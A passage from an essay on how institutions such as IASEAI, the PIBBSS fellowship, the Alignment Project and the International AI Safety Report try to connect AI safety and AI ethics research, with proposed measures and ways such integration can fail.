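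The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items, arranged alphabetically by first author, so papers on very different subjects can appear side by side. One on whether leading models can act stealthily (first author Phuong) ends on page 556, and one on whether AI companies exaggerate their environmental virtues (first author Potasznik) begins on page 557. The mixed order doesn't show whether the papers use each other's ideas. To find out, somebody could classify all 58 with the method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied to the wider literature. If far more than 5% engaged with the other field, the conference would at least be attracting different work.

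It is unclear whether the Paris conference changed how its attendees worked. In Bo and colleagues' survey, which recruited mainly from those attendees, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Such people may have attended because they already worked across fields. Bo and colleagues ran the survey only once, so it cannot show whether respondents collaborated more after the conference than before.

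### Recruiting from other disciplines

The PIBBSS fellowship recruits individual researchers from the natural and social sciences and gives them several months to work on AI safety with a mentor. The initials stood for "Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems", and the organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. It was founded on the idea that people who study how animals, markets or societies behave may know something useful about how AI systems will behave.

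This design deals directly with lack of access, because a biologist gets a mentor, an income and an introduction to employers who would not recognise her referees. It does less to change career incentives. If she returns to biology, her department may not value what she wrote during the fellowship, and if she stays in AI safety, she will be competing with people who have trained in machine learning for years.

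A fellow's later career is also an ambiguous measure of a fellowship's success. If a biologist spends three months learning to train models, gets a job at an AI company and never uses her biology again, the fellowship has produced a safety researcher but has not brought biology into AI safety. A better measure would be whether former fellows use methods or results from their old discipline, and whether colleagues without that training adopt them.

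A count of fellows who found safety jobs also needs a comparison. If 12 of 20 fellows work in the field two years later, the programme looks effective. If 10 of the 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place do so as well, it has probably made little difference to who enters the field, although it may have changed what they do there. (These numbers are invented.)

### Paying for work from several fields

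The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, in 2025 with £15 million. The fund's research agenda includes economics, game theory and cognitive science, as well as cryptography, complexity theory and several branches of machine learning. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the 2019 paper "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists".

Bo and colleagues nevertheless mention the fund as an example of grants aimed mainly at technical safety. They argue that when a funder describes its topics in technical terms, people who study human behaviour conclude that it does not want their methods and never apply. This would be hard to detect from a list of awards. A fund that receives 200 proposals from computer scientists and four from psychologists, and supports a quarter of each group, treats the applicants equally but still pays for 50 projects in computer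 science and one in psychology.

The criticism seems only partly fair to the Alignment Project, because its agenda names economic theory and cognitive science, which both study human behaviour. But these are among the easiest social sciences for a computer scientist to use, because they produce models and experiments. An ethnographer who wants to spend a year inside an AI company would have more reason to wonder whether to apply.

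Bo and colleagues want funders to allow for the higher cost of studying people. One of their interviewees, a grant reviewer, had seen promising movement towards including sociotechnical research.

### Writing a report together

Experts from different fields are asked to agree on the text of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its contributors are mostly computer scientists, but for the 2025 edition they also included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and John McDermid, who studies the safety of engineered systems.

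The 2025 edition described some disagreements openly, although a report with so many contributors could easily have included only what nobody objects to. For example, it reported a wide range of expert opinion on how likely people are to lose control of AI within several years. This is more useful to a minister than a vague compromise, but she also needs to know why experts disagree. They may expect different technical progress, accept different kinds of evidence or disagree about how much risk is tolerable. New data might settle a dispute about technical progress but not one about tolerable risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the field lacks a shared vocabulary for such distinctions.

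Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and extinction and largely neglected bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition, which did cover bias, but their complaint fits the narrower 2026 edition better. There may be good reasons for the narrower scope, but it shows that a report can draw contributors from many fields and still cover a limited range of subjects. Roytburg and Miller make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which discuss fairness in detail but offer few technical solutions and do not address long-term catastrophes.

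### Shared benchmarks, mixed panels and joint doctorates

Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that tests for safety and fairness together. A model would have to resist jailbreaking (attempts to talk it out of its restrictions) and treat groups of people equally. The proposal is attractive because improving one can worsen the other. In one of the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, Ghazi and colleagues give a mathematical example, proving that learning that is both robust and private is harder than learning that is only one or the other. Separate tests could therefore make two goals look achievable together when no model can fully meet both.

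Much depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. In this invented example, both are out of 100:

| Model | Resistance to jailbreaking | Fairness | Average | Passes if both must reach 85? | Passes if jailbreaking must reach 90 and fairness 75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 78 | 88 | No | Yes |
| B | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | No |

The models differ in ways that the average doesn't show, and which one is acceptable depends on the pass marks. An engineer can measure the scores but has no special authority to choose the pass marks. Safety and ethics researchers would have to negotiate them, which may be the most useful part of the exercise. Leaving the choice to whoever wrote the software would repeat the mistake that programmers made with the four-fifths rule.

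Roytburg and Miller also suggest combining methods. Interpretability research could help auditors find out why a hiring model ranks women lower. Safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, to work out whose values an AI system should learn. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also prefer to start from shared problems, because merging whole communities may be neither possible nor desirable. Among other things, they suggest studying groups of AI systems that are each safe alone but cause harm together. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field discussed this, although economists and sociologists have long studied how individually sensible behaviour can produce bad collective results.

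For conferences, Roytburg and Miller propose joint tracks, mixed review panels, and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Some joint venues already have mixed leadership. According to its call for papers, AIES (2026) draws its programme chairs each year from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. But the chairs do not review every paper, so a lawyer's submission could still go to three computer scientists. Mixed leadership also does not ensure engagement between safety and ethics. Of the roughly 1,775 AIES and FAccT papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, only 71 (4%) engaged substantially with safety.

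A computer science student who is required to have a social scientist as a co-author could ask one to read the final draft and add a paragraph. The rule would then reward the part of collaboration that is easy to measure, as the bonus for test scores did in the teacher example. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking each pair to agree on a question and a method before they collect any data.

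Joint doctoral training exists on a small scale. A British doctoral training centre in language processing, which involves Edinburgh University's schools of informatics and of philosophy, psychology and language sciences, supported Gyevnár's work. He later wrote one of the main studies of the gap between safety and ethics. One successful graduate proves little about the effect of the training, because students who apply to such a centre probably have broad interests already. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat joint doctorates and shared standards for peer review as open questions.

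Bo and colleagues suggest cheaper measures, such as a second supervisor from another field, funded visits to other departments and a track for human research in existing safety fellowships. A second supervisor might have helped the student who planned to hide his social interests inside an ordinary computing doctorate, if the first supervisor had agreed to share control. Bo and colleagues also interviewed a non-profit manager who already pays for student fellowships at universities, partly because universities have formal ethics review, which her organisation lacks.

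### How integration can go wrong

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that forcing fields together can weaken them. If safety and ethics researchers have to agree on one definition of harm, they may settle on one too vague to guide either group. Separate groups are also less likely to share a mistake. A lawyer and an engineer who independently find the same fault in a system provide stronger evidence of it than two people who worked from the same assumptions. Some disagreements also reflect differences in values that people may reasonably keep.

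Institutions can also put groups in the same venue without requiring them to engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences where each community states its priorities and nobody asks hard questions. Such meetings can help build coalitions, but they can also make the groups seem united while researchers reinvent each other's methods. Participants may even adopt the other side's language to hide that they haven't changed their approach.

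One field can also absorb another. Bo and colleagues use the history of human–computer interaction as a warning. The field began with the quantitative methods of computer science and engineering and later brought in theories from cognitive science and philosophy. But its researchers often sidelined or misread qualitative work, and people who valued it had to campaign for its acceptance. AI safety could similarly welcome social scientists only if they run experiments with large samples and a single numerical result.

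Bo and colleagues think this is already happening in uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance, usually with a randomised trial. They say these studies mostly reproduce the standards of machine learning, with controlled conditions and average effects. The complaint is a little unfair, because medical researchers also use randomised trials, which are the best way to find out whether a model helps novices on average. But an average doesn't explain how the model helps. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, some people never uploaded an image, and long interviews might have revealed whether they forgot, saw no need or did not know how.

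### Adding people for show

Bo and colleagues compare human-washing, their term for including people mainly for appearance, with "participation washing", in which a project consults people without giving them real influence. They worry that conferences will start to require human participants and that researchers will include them only to meet the requirement.

Suppose a team builds a tool for explaining a medical model's decisions. Twelve students rate it 4.3 out of 5 for clarity, and the team claims that it will help doctors make safer decisions. Even a perfect score could not support that claim, because the students were not doctors and made no decisions. The team could have tested the claim by having doctors diagnose cases with and without the tool. A reviewer could detect many studies with this flaw by asking what result would have made the researchers withdraw their conclusion.

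A small study can be sound, rather than human-washing, if the researcher claims only to have found a problem and not to have measured how common it is. If a chatbot's advice confuses 30% of its users, a researcher who observes ten randomly chosen users has a 97% chance of seeing at least one confused person, and may learn what caused the confusion. But ten users are too few to estimate accurately how common the confusion is. If three of them are confused, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

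Bo and colleagues' recommendations carry a similar risk. They oppose making human research compulsory before people know how to do it well, but they also want expert panels to mandate a mix of disciplines and methods. A panel could satisfy that rule by including one sociologist and ignoring her advice. A better rule might require the panel to respond in writing to each member's main objection, which would at least leave a record of how it handled her advice.

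### Looking for a changed method or decision

Attendance shows that people were in the same place, and co-authorship shows that they put their names on the same paper. Neither shows that anybody learned a method or used it in a decision. The published figures for IASEAI cover attendance, papers and grants. The same distinction applies to the other three institutions:

| Institution | What is easy to count | What would show a deeper effect |
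|---|---|---|
| IASEAI | People attending, papers published | An author changes a study because of a method from another field |
| PIBBSS | Fellows from each discipline, later jobs | Former fellows' methods spread to colleagues with different training |
| Alignment Project | Proposals and awards in each field | A result from economics or cognitive science changes how developers train or test a model |
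| *International AI Safety Report* | Contributors' disciplines, countries involved | A government changes a rule or budget because of a finding |

The existing network studies cannot fill this gap. Roytburg and Miller's data end in 2025 and do not include IASEAI's conference. A new count in 2028 might show more joint papers, but the subject is growing and universities are hiring, so the number could have risen without the conference. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would also be misleading, since the people most interested in collaboration are the most likely to attend.

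A conference could run a fairer test at little cost. Suppose 200 technical papers each receive one extra review before the final deadline. A lottery assigns 100 of them to a social scientist or lawyer and the rest to another technical researcher. Readers who do not know which group each paper was in then compare the drafts with the final versions. If 20 papers in the first group change how they treat users, organisations or the law, compared with 8 in the second, the difference is 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 21). The readers would also need to judge whether each change improved the paper, because an author may add a paragraph on ethics just to satisfy a reviewer.
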